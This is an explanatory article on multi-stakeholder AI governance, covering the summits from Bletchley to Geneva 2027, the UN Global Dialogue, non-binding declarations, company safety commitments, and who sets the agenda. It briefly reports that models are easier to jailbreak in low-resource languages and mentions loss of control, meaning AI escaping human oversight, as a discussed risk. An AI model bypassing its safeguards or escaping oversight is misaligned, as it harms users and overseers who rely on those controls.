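# Multi-stakeholder AI governance: how governments, companies and scientists share responsibility for AI safety

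## The AI summits and what they produce

Multi-stakeholder AI governance is the attempt to manage the risks and uses of artificial intelligence through talks among governments, companies, researchers and civil society (organisations that are neither state nor business, such as rights groups, trade unions and consumer bodies), whether or not each has a say in the decision. In a multilateral process, by contrast, only states decide. The best-known multi-stakeholder talks on AI are a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and Switzerland is preparing a fifth in Geneva for June 2027.

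Britain called the first summit over *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when the delegates met in 2023 but had fallen far behind by 2026. Very few firms could build such models. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists seven leading developers that had published their safety policies five days before the summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

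Governments had few ways to check what these companies made. At the summit, Britain launched what it described as the world's first *AI safety institute*, a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. No treaty covered the models. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was still negotiating what the UK government called the first intergovernmental treaty on AI, which dealt with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The summit's participants expected considerably more powerful models within a year and thought they had little time to act.

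### The meetings

On 1 November 2023, participants in the Bletchley summit discussed risks in open roundtables, and the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to cooperate on understanding the danger. On 2 November, a smaller group discussed how to test new models. The UK government's record of that session, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, but not China.

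Those same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, which South Korea and Britain co-hosted in May 2024. The leaders met by video link on the first day, and ministers met on the second. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains three texts: the leaders' declaration, an annex on cooperation between AI safety institutes, and a longer statement from the ministers of 27 countries and the EU. China did not join any of the three, although a Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, joined the company promises that the two hosts announced on the opening day.

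France invited a wider range of participants to its February 2025 summit and broadened the agenda. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the summit statement in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). A note above the text limits it to non-military uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits. About sixty states endorsed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, attributes the British refusal to complaints that the text was unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. It infers the American position from the vice president's speech at the summit, in which he called for more talk of opportunity and criticised European regulation.

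The India summit was partly a trade fair. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that heads of state, technology executives and policymakers met over five days, and that it was the first summit in the series hosted by a country of the Global South. Singh and colleagues put the number of visitors at roughly 600,000, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. The theme had moved from safety to the impact of AI on development. The United States and the United Kingdom returned to the list of endorsers, and China and Russia also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, and later endorsements brought the total to 92.

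None of these meetings has a founding charter. The Bletchley Declaration provides for a second summit only in a closing line, where the governments "look forward to meeting again in 2024". Each summit exists because some government offers to pay for it. By contrast, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance rests on General Assembly Resolution 79/325, which the member states adopted by consensus, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. It is the first forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate and a place for every state. The Dialogue meets annually. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and reconvenes in New York in May 2027, a month before the Swiss summit.

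The Dialogue's mandate settles who may attend and whether it will meet again, but does not give it power to make rules. The first session showed how little the delegations had in common. An EJIL: Talk! analysis of the written statements found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Access to the technology was a recurring theme. The statements contained very little about where states should discuss how to keep AI from endangering peace or security.

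### Geneva 2027 and after

Switzerland's selection as the 2027 host shows how informally summit hosts are chosen. The Swiss Federal Council declared its willingness to host in a press release on 28 January, *AI Summit 2027* (2026), and left the final decision to the coming summit in Delhi. Three weeks later in Delhi, President Guy Parmelin announced that Geneva would host the next summit and the United Arab Emirates the one in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026).

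The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the official notice from the Swiss communications office, gives equal priority to AI as a source of prosperity and to its safe and trustworthy use. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. A series of preparatory events, called the "Road to Geneva", is open to businesses, researchers and civil society as well as governments.

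The Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on the 2027 Geneva summit, a small budget by summit standards, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It will accept sponsors on the condition that they have no influence over the strategy, the official agenda or the political results. Announcing this rule early is sensible, though it has not yet been tested at a summit.

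Swiss aims for the event are less settled than the motto suggests. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, told a business audience in September 2026 that the chief aim was to show Switzerland as the best place to invest in AI projects. He placed the state's role under "trust" and added that no country could answer the open questions of AI regulation alone. In *Parldigi direkt*, a column of 25 November, the Green member of parliament Andrey (2026) described a motion from all the parliamentary groups that demands greater ambition and the funds to match. By his account, the government hesitated at first and now recommends accepting it. Andrey wants international ground rules for extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy or large banks, and independent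 capacity to test models, since the makers still largely test their own. He is an advocate for the motion, so his account of the government's change of position deserves some caution.

| Meeting | Host | Who attended | Main texts | Stated theme | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society | Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024); chair's statements | Safe development of frontier AI | UK government |
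| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Leaders by video; ministers, with selected companies, academics and civil society | Seoul Declaration (10 countries and the EU); Ministerial Statement (27 and the EU); Frontier AI Safety Commitments (16 companies) | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Australian government |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France | Participants from over 100 countries | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet (without the US and UK) | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Digital Watch |
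| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | India | About 600,000 visitors; 22 heads of state or government | New Delhi Declaration (92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund); Frontier AI Impact Commitments (13 companies) | People, planet and progress | Singh and colleagues |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, 6–7 July 2026 | United Nations | Over 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states | Statements by individual delegations | AI governance, in a forum open to all states | EJIL: Talk! |
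| Geneva AI Summit, 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | Governments, international organisations, companies, academia and civil society | None yet | Bridging innovation and trust | BAKOM |

### The legal status of the texts

None of the summit texts is a treaty, which is a written agreement between states that they intend international law to govern. States usually ratify a treaty, formally accepting its obligations. Leaders issued the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and it has no clause on entry into force or on disputes. Singh and colleagues write that governments "ratified" it, but it contained no treaty obligations to ratify.

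A *leaders' declaration*, like the ministers' statement that sometimes accompanies it, is a political text that governments negotiate and put their names to. A state that ignores it may lose face, and other states can quote it back, but no court will enforce it. The wording reflects this lack of legal force. In the Bletchley declaration, governments "resolve", "affirm" and "encourage", often with "as appropriate" nearby, and the short New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

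The EU formally treated the statement it endorsed in Paris as a non-binding instrument. The Council of the European Union's note to the member states' ambassadors, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), bears the line "Approval of an NBI", the Council's shorthand for such an instrument. The member states then voted in writing. The Council's *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE* (2025) shows that the vote opened on 5 February and closed the next evening, with every delegation in favour. A treaty would also have had to go to the European Parliament.

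A *chair's statement* is weaker still, because it is the host's own account of a discussion and the other participants do not sign it. The host can therefore include ideas that the participants would not all agree to. In the Bletchley summary, for instance, the British hosts noted that several participants wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law eventually, and that someone had suggested treating models as dangerous until their makers prove them safe.

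The wording of the Bletchley testing plan differs between the summit's own documents. According to the record of the testing session, governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in their own testing capability, and they recognise an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations happen. The overall summary, which the UK government published on the same day, describes an agreement to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. Later accounts tend to repeat this stronger version, but the session record is a better basis for holding a government to the plan.

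The company promises are *voluntary commitments*, which are public promises by a company or a state that no law obliges it to keep. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at Seoul. Each promised to publish a *safety framework*, a policy on how it will measure severe risks from its models and what it will do if they reach set thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one such framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes similar documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. The first frameworks came before the Seoul commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates them to September 2023, two months before Bletchley, and counts four more companies that joined the commitments after Seoul.

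The Seoul commitments are fairly strong in content. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text preserved by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, the companies promise that in the extreme case they will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The text includes no penalties or inspections, and the companies need only explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises and said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

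The thirteen companies that signed the New Delhi commitments agreed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to improve the testing of models in under-represented languages and cultures. These commitments are voluntary, like the Seoul promises, but rather easier to meet. They do not replace the Seoul promises, which remain in place for the companies that made them.

A *scientific report* creates no obligations because it contains findings rather than promises. At Bletchley, the countries present backed a report on the state of the science of frontier AI, and the British government commissioned Bengio to lead the writing. An interim edition appeared in time for the Seoul summit. The ministers there did little more than "note" its publication, but they resolved to work together on further reports.

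The safety institutes are the only product of the summits with staff and budgets. Each is under national authority, so a government can change its institute without asking the other summit countries. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and refocused it on risks with security implications. In June 2025, the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Singh and colleagues say takes a more pro-innovation approach and gives priority to national security.

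## What "multi-stakeholder" means and who takes part in decisions

Summit hosts usually describe AI safety governance as multi-stakeholder, although governments control the safety institutes and companies write their own safety frameworks. The term comes from internet governance, but nobody used it during the founding of ICANN, the Californian non-profit that administers the internet's domain names, according to the Internet Governance Project's *The power to govern ourselves* (2024). People talked about "privatization" instead. The Clinton administration wanted a global internet community to govern itself through private contracts, without top-down regulation by governments.

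Other governments wanted a larger role. The US Commerce Department held the contract with ICANN, and many states objected to what they saw as American control of the internet. A UN summit in Geneva in 2003 did not settle the dispute, so Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, set up a 40-member working group to define internet governance. The World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) adopted the group's definition of internet governance as the development and application of shared principles, rules and procedures "by governments, the private sector and civil society, in their respective roles".

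The Agenda, which gave multi-stakeholder governance its standard formula, then sets out each group's role. It includes everyone but reserves policy decisions for states, stating that policy authority over public questions "is the sovereign right of States". Business has an important role in technical and economic matters, and civil society has one "especially at community level".

Raymond and DeNardis (2015) trace this wording in *Multistakeholderism* to the dispute over American control. Most members of the working group were senior government officials. The United States stayed out, and the group included no one from the main bodies that set the internet's technical standards.

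### A stricter definition

Raymond and DeNardis wanted a definition of multi-stakeholder governance that could classify real cases. Their definition requires "two or more classes of actors engaged in a common governance enterprise" on issues the actors regard as public, with procedural rules that spread authority among them. The four classes are states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society, which allows eleven combinations of two or more.

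Authority can take four forms in their scheme. In a hierarchy, one party commands and the others must obey. In anarchy, no one has authority. The other two forms lie between these and are kinds of *polyarchy*, in which several parties hold authority. The parties may have different powers, like the branches of a government, or similar ones, like voters with one vote each. Raymond and DeNardis count only the two kinds of polyarchy as multi-stakeholder, because a party at the bottom of a hierarchy is simply governed, and without any accepted rules there is no common enterprise to take part in. Combining these two forms of authority with the eleven combinations gives 22 types.

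Diplomats use "multi-stakeholder" more loosely, even where some of the groups have no say in the decision. The Global Commission on Internet Governance asked for more than Raymond and DeNardis do. It wanted affected parties to be able to join in decisions while "no single interest can unilaterally capture control", as quoted in Global Partners Digital's *New study published on multistakeholder governance*. Raymond and DeNardis found that internet governance often falls short of its multi-stakeholder rhetoric.

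Their definition has one odd result. It does not require civil society, so a deal between governments and companies can qualify.

Several neighbouring arrangements are easy to confuse with multi-stakeholder governance:

- In a *multilateral decision*, only states decide, however many observers sit in the room.
- In a *consultation*, a government asks outsiders for their views and then decides alone. This is a hierarchy with good manners.
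- In *self-regulation*, firms make rules for themselves. The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul belong here.
- In *co-regulation*, industry helps to draft the rules and the state backs them with law, as with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

### Four tests

Labelling a process as either multi-stakeholder or not hides most of these differences. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, called the label too crude and complained that processes with little openness had adopted it. He proposed four largely independent criteria instead. The same approach works for the AI meetings if we ask who is invited, who speaks, who drafts the text, and who decides whether to adopt it. Drafting deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the people who decide often see only a nearly finished text.

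The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the attendees at Bletchley as 27 governments besides the host, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 industry bodies and seven multilateral organisations. A large majority were therefore non-state bodies. Universities and think tanks made up much of the academic and civil society group, which also included a British state research funder and an African Union human rights commission, but no trade union or consumer organisation. Half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

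On the first day of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the different groups sat together at roundtables. The second day was more selective. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) described a session for a small group that included the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore on video. A session with leading AI companies followed. British ministers chaired the day's other roundtables. One recommended a "multistakeholder approach, bringing in academia and civil society", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

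Only governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and the British hosts wrote the summaries. Companies took part in one decision, the plan for testing new models. This agreement between states and firms was the closest the summit came to shared authority in Raymond and DeNardis's sense.

The guest list shrank at the Seoul summit, and civil society lost the most places. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments, 18 industry bodies and nine academic and civil society bodies. The list of governments is probably incomplete, since ministers from 27 countries joined the statement. The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024) reported that South Korea left China out of the leaders' session and that its presidential office named Samsung, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the invited businesses. Governments agreed on the declarations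 and companies decided what to promise, but civil society had no comparable text.

**Paris.** France set up a steering committee and working groups that brought together different kinds of participants, which could have given outsiders a role in the drafting. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) judge that the groups' impact varied and note that access to the main summit was restricted. In *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for 'More Inclusive' AI*, Park (2025) complains that the final statement promised inclusive AI but left unclear how the people AI affects would help to bring it about.

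The New Delhi summit was much more open. The public could attend, civil society held sessions on the main programme, and the government set up working groups and expert groups in advance. Even so, Hickok and colleagues found that these discussions had little connection to the decisions. The organisers did not admit civil society on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Hickok and colleagues write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". The image they remember from the summit is of Modi holding hands with a row of technology executives, mostly American and all men.

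They call this pattern a "participation paradox". Civil society receives more and more invitations to speak, but has almost no part in *agenda-setting* (deciding which problems are discussed) or in decisions. The four writers have an interest in this conclusion, because they work for the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics and rights groups, and for a research centre in Delhi, and both organisations want civil society to have more influence. They also ran a convention of more than 400 people alongside the summit. Their article offers observations rather than a systematic count, but the main texts of the four summits support its claim about decisions, because every party to those texts is a state, an intergovernmental body or a company.

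**The UN Global Dialogue.** The UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue through a 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. Under the resolution, the Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and draft the summary. In 2026 they were the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador.

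Other groups could take part in several ways. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions, IT-Online reported. The plan for the thematic sessions paired a government chair with one from outside government, according to CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit*. But in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions said there were few chances for direct exchange with governments. They also asked the organisers to tell speakers clearly when they were on the list and to announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead, which suggests that some of them found the process frustrating.

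The important drafting is still to come. The co-chairs of the 2027 session must hold intergovernmental consultations to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for AI governance. They must consider other stakeholders' contributions, but only governments negotiate. Although the Dialogue is open, it is therefore a large consultation attached to a multilateral process. Aneja and Gupta (2026) make much the same criticism in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and want formal channels through which civil society evidence can shape the Dialogue's priorities and recommendations.

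| Process | Who is invited | Who speaks | Who drafts | Who decides | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 governments, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 industry bodies | All groups on day one; selected leaders and companies in the main sessions of day two | Governments; the host alone for the summaries | Governments; companies too on the testing plan | UK government; The National |
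| Seoul, 2024 | At least 20 governments, 18 industry bodies, nine academic and civil society bodies | Leaders, then ministers, with selected guests | Governments for the declarations | Governments; companies on their own promises | UK government |
| Paris, 2025 | All groups, with restricted access to the main summit | All groups in preparatory work; fewer at the main summit | Governments, with advice from mixed groups | Governments | Hickok and colleagues |
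| New Delhi, 2026 | All groups and the general public | All groups, but civil society was shut out on the day of the prime minister's speech | Governments, with working groups alongside | Governments; companies on their own promises | Hickok and colleagues |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026–27 | All states and relevant stakeholders | All groups, with mixed chairs for thematic sessions | Two ambassadors as co-chairs | Governments, on the "common understandings" of 2027 | UN General Assembly; CADE |

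### Who should have a say

Arguments for giving non-state parties real influence usually start with the people whom the decisions will affect. Taggart and Abraham, in *Norm dynamics in a post-hegemonic world*, describe the underlying norm that everyone who affects a global problem, or is affected by it, should help to address it. Raymond and DeNardis mention an older principle behind multilateral diplomacy, that those who are subject to rules should write them. This principle justifies having a treaty that binds only states negotiated by states alone. Rules on AI would bind companies and affect almost everyone else, so the same principle seems to call for wider participation.

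The argument that governments already represent their people in decisions about AI is fairly convincing in a democracy whose parliament takes an interest in the subject. It is much less convincing where people cannot vote their government out, as was the case for several governments at the Bletchley summit.

The argument from expertise is easier to test. At a convention in Geneva two days after the Dialogue opened, researchers from a network of institutions in the Global South explained that users can more easily *jailbreak* AI models, or get around their safeguards, in languages with little written material online. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) records their complaint that the usual benchmarks miss this danger. A summit of ministers and large developers could easily miss it too. Knowing about a problem is a reason to be heard and to help with the wording,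 but it isn't by itself a reason to be given a vote.

Advocates also claim that wider participation makes the outcome more legitimate. Hickok and colleagues expect people to judge global AI governance by whether it lives up to its multi-stakeholder language. That may be true, but Park warns of "ethics-washing", where a show of engagement improves the reputation of a harmful technology. A government can gain legitimacy by including civil society while giving it nothing in return. This works better when more people believe that participation confers legitimacy.

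Opponents' first objection is that nobody elects companies or campaign groups. Gleckman, in *Multistakeholderism*, sees the whole idea as a new way for corporations to try to govern the world. Large firms already make many decisions that shape people's daily lives, and an official role in governance would add public authority to that private power. This objection is serious, and the usual replies (disclose conflicts of interest, let no single interest take control) only partly answer it.

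But the lack of an electoral mandate counts mostly against companies, which already have the best access of any non-state group at the summits. Excluding civil society on these grounds while executives meet heads of government makes the imbalance worse. Companies can also influence policy without a summit seat. Civil society groups do lack a mandate, and they may answer to their funders more than to the public, which is a good reason to deny them a veto but a poor reason to keep them from seeing a draft.

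Involving more people can also slow decisions. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the Bletchley summit, defended a guest list of around 100 because the venue was small and he wanted a focused meeting. Park, who favours more engagement, admits that stakeholders often want incompatible things and that somebody eventually has to choose between them. The delay depends on how much power participants have. If every group had to consent, there might be no agreement. Publishing a draft, inviting comments and explaining which ones the drafters rejected would take perhaps a few weeks, and even the shortest gap between two summits, from Bletchley to Seoul, was more than six months.

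The last objection is that only states can make law. The Tunis Agenda rests on this idea, and it is decisive for a binding treaty, which parliaments and governments would have to adopt no matter who had helped to write it. But the summits do not make law, and companies adopt their own promises without a vote by states. The fact that only states can make law therefore cannot explain why civil society has no part in choosing a summit's topics or drafting its declaration.

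This suggests that participants should have different rights at different stages of a decision. DeNardis and Raymond had already objected to treating multi-stakeholder governance as a value in itself. At the AI summits, civil society has a strong case for helping with the agenda and the drafting, but only a weak claim to a vote on what states promise, and companies' claim is no stronger.

### Governments at the edge of the room

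Many states are not properly represented either. In its summary of the Bletchley summit, the UK government acknowledged that developing countries may lack the means to build AI but will still feel its effects. The attendance list included only three African governments (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and one from Latin America (Brazil). None of the four was among the governments named for Sunak's small session on the second day. At Seoul, Rwanda was the only African government on the published list, and the leaders' declaration carried only the names of rich countries and the EU.

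In a press release from ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table". Poorer countries used the opportunity, and more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta. They also point out that the United States stayed outside the process or at its edge. This is a painful trade-off for poorer countries, because the forum where they have the most equal place lacks the government with the most direct authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

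Taking part also costs money. The General Assembly encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions towards travel for delegates from developing countries, but it did not set aside a fund for this. An AI company could therefore help pay for the delegates who discuss how to govern it. All donors must make their contributions public. Visas are another obstacle, and the five coalitions asked the UN secretariat to help participants from the Global South obtain them.

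Even when delegates from poorer countries take part in decisions, they depend on others for much of what they know. Participants at the Geneva convention said that institutions in the Global South rely on richer countries for computing power and safety expertise. A ministry that cannot test a model has to trust results from the developer or a foreign institute.

Inviting more academic and civil society bodies to Bletchley would have tilted the meeting further towards rich countries if they had been chosen in the same way, because most of the 46 that attended were British or American. A government's participation is also no substitute for its people's. IT-Online reports that governments and other groups set different priorities in their submissions to the Dialogue. The five coalitions, which included groups from the Global South, wanted every discussion grounded in human rights, a subject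 missing from the Group of 77's statement.

Aneja and Gupta therefore propose recurring regional meetings with funding and a mandate to shape the Dialogue's priorities. Another proposal, the Citizens' Track, would link hundreds of community assemblies to the next Dialogue and to the 2027 summit in Geneva. Neither exists yet on the scale its supporters want. Hickok and colleagues fear that fewer people from poorer countries will take part when the summit moves back to Europe.

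The Swiss hosts have at least adopted the term, with minister Albert Rösti calling for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process at the Dialogue's opening, according to *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (SWI swissinfo.ch, 2026). Giving civil society and poorer countries a real part in drafting the Geneva text would be a bigger change than the open preparatory events.

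## Who decides what counts as a safety problem

A summit's host government has usually chosen the subject before anyone drafts the text. This is part of *agenda-setting*, which means deciding what to discuss and what to leave out. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the American political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that agenda-setting is a form of power in its own right. Many of their colleagues measured power by picking a public dispute and seeing who won. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method misses disputes that never begin, because a group also has power if it can confine debate to questions that do not threaten it. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack an old university policy at the next faculty meeting but stays silent when the moment comes, so the policy survives without anyone outvoting him.

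Silence about a problem is hard to study because it leaves no record. The AI summits are an unusually good case because four hosts produced texts on roughly the same subject within 27 months, so anyone can compare the texts to see which topics were added or dropped.

Governments, companies and scientists each shape the agenda differently. A host government picks the theme and builds the programme around it. Companies know the most about their own models and employ many of the people who understand them. Scientists say which risks are supported by good evidence, and ministers can easily put off dealing with a risk that scientists call speculative.

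However, scientific advice alone cannot settle the agenda. According to the UK government's summary of the Bletchley roundtables, participants discussed loss of control, meaning advanced AI that escapes human oversight. They thought that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody had enough evidence to rule one out from future models. Whether to act or wait without that evidence is a political question.

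### From catastrophic risk to development

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the idea of Britain's 2023 AI summit to 2018, when a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit with a different agenda, the ethical use of AI. The committee thought the technology's real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. For several years afterwards, British policy dealt mainly with bias, transparency and jobs.

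This changed quickly after the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023, researchers and executives, including the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three company heads met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak the same month, discussed existential risk and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI. Sunak announced a summit in June.

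The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) limited the meeting mainly to two kinds of risk: misuse, such as an AI-assisted biological or cyber-attack, and loss of control. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, British officials defended this narrow scope by saying that the G7, the OECD and other forums already dealt with the rest. That defence is reasonable, but the decision gave the new subject its own summit and left the older ones to existing committees.

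Even the word "frontier" came partly from industry. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* (2023) reports that they defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier" "an undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation. Taken literally, the companies' definition did exclude existing models. The governments at Bletchley adopted the word but defined it to cover models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, which included GPT-4 and its rivals.

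Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to Sunak, coordinated by two digital rights groups and the TUC, the British trade union federation. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), from Connected by Data, one of the two groups, quotes the signatories' complaint that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The signatories wanted action on threats "in the here and now".

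The hosts did give these concerns some attention. One of the four roundtables on risk dealt with elections, crime and inequality, and the governments called bias, privacy and fairness "critically important" in the Bletchley Declaration. But the work programme at the end of the declaration is about frontier risk, with little on the other issues.

Some ideas about frontier risk disappeared too. The roundtable on loss of control had raised the possibility of restricting frontier development more tightly, or even pausing parts of it. The UK government's summary of the whole summit lists eight more ambitious policies for later meetings, but not a pause.

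The hosts of the Seoul summit put innovation and inclusivity beside safety in the title of the leaders' declaration. The summit's main addition on safety was the set of severe-risk thresholds in the companies' commitments. Ritchie and colleagues note that these thresholds drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The companies therefore supplied the central idea as well as the commitments. Critics at Seoul asked for mandatory commitments and for tests of how AI systems affect people in real settings, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* (2025).

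France changed the theme much more. It organised its summit around five streams: AI in public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Only trust and governance were close to what delegates had discussed at Bletchley. Safety had already begun to move into separate meetings. ITPro's *UK to host AI Safety Summit in San Francisco* (2024) reported that Britain would gather developers in San Francisco in November 2024 to discuss how to carry out the Seoul promises, while the Paris summit would take up openness, governance, work and culture.

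The Paris statement added concerns about market concentration, AI's environmental impact, its effects on jobs and the digital divide between rich and poor countries. The emphasis on existential threats faded. President Emmanuel Macron also had other aims. Shortly before the summit, he announced 109 billion euros of private investment in French data centres and AI projects, and at the summit he launched Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest with Google and Salesforce among its core partners.

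The United States and Britain both refused to sign, but they raised different concerns. Britain complained about national security, in effect asking for more of one kind of safety, while Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Neither government fully explained its decision. Computer Weekly found the reasons still unclear after the summit and quoted a British spokesperson who said only that Britain signs what is in its national interest.

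The signatures also make Washington and Europe look further apart than they are. At the same summit, Macron and the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised simpler rules, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to cut "red tape". Soon afterwards, the EU abandoned a planned directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to seek redress. When Britain renamed its AI safety institute, it also removed bias and freedom of expression from the institute's work.

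India widened the agenda of the New Delhi summit to include skills, languages, AI's energy use, and access to computing power and data. In choosing this theme, India was partly making a claim about who should set the agenda, since earlier hosts had built their summits around the makers of frontier models. Singh and colleagues found that the New Delhi Declaration never uses the word "safety" and refers instead to "secure and trusted AI". Safety remained on the agenda at a lower level, where a working group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems in the Global South.

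Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control, national security and child safety "with greater urgency than ever". None of these topics appeared in the official outcome. Poorer countries also lost out, because the declaration called for fair access to AI but did not address the United States and China's control of about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance in his speech and invited other countries to build their "sovereign" AI on American technology. Any text that challenged this arrangement would probably have lost the American endorsement.

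Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul text, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The counts are rough, but they show a clear decline. The texts differ in length, and the exact phrase occurs only four times in the body of the Bletchley Declaration, so Singh and colleagues seem to have counted "safety" more widely.

### Loss or correction

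Many people who worry about catastrophic risk regard this history as a loss, and they have a good argument. A country can train its workers or subsidise its hospitals' software on its own, but it cannot protect itself alone from a dangerous model that someone builds abroad and releases online. Governments therefore most need to cooperate on extreme risks. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly after the Paris summit that like-minded countries would have to find other forums for the safety agenda.

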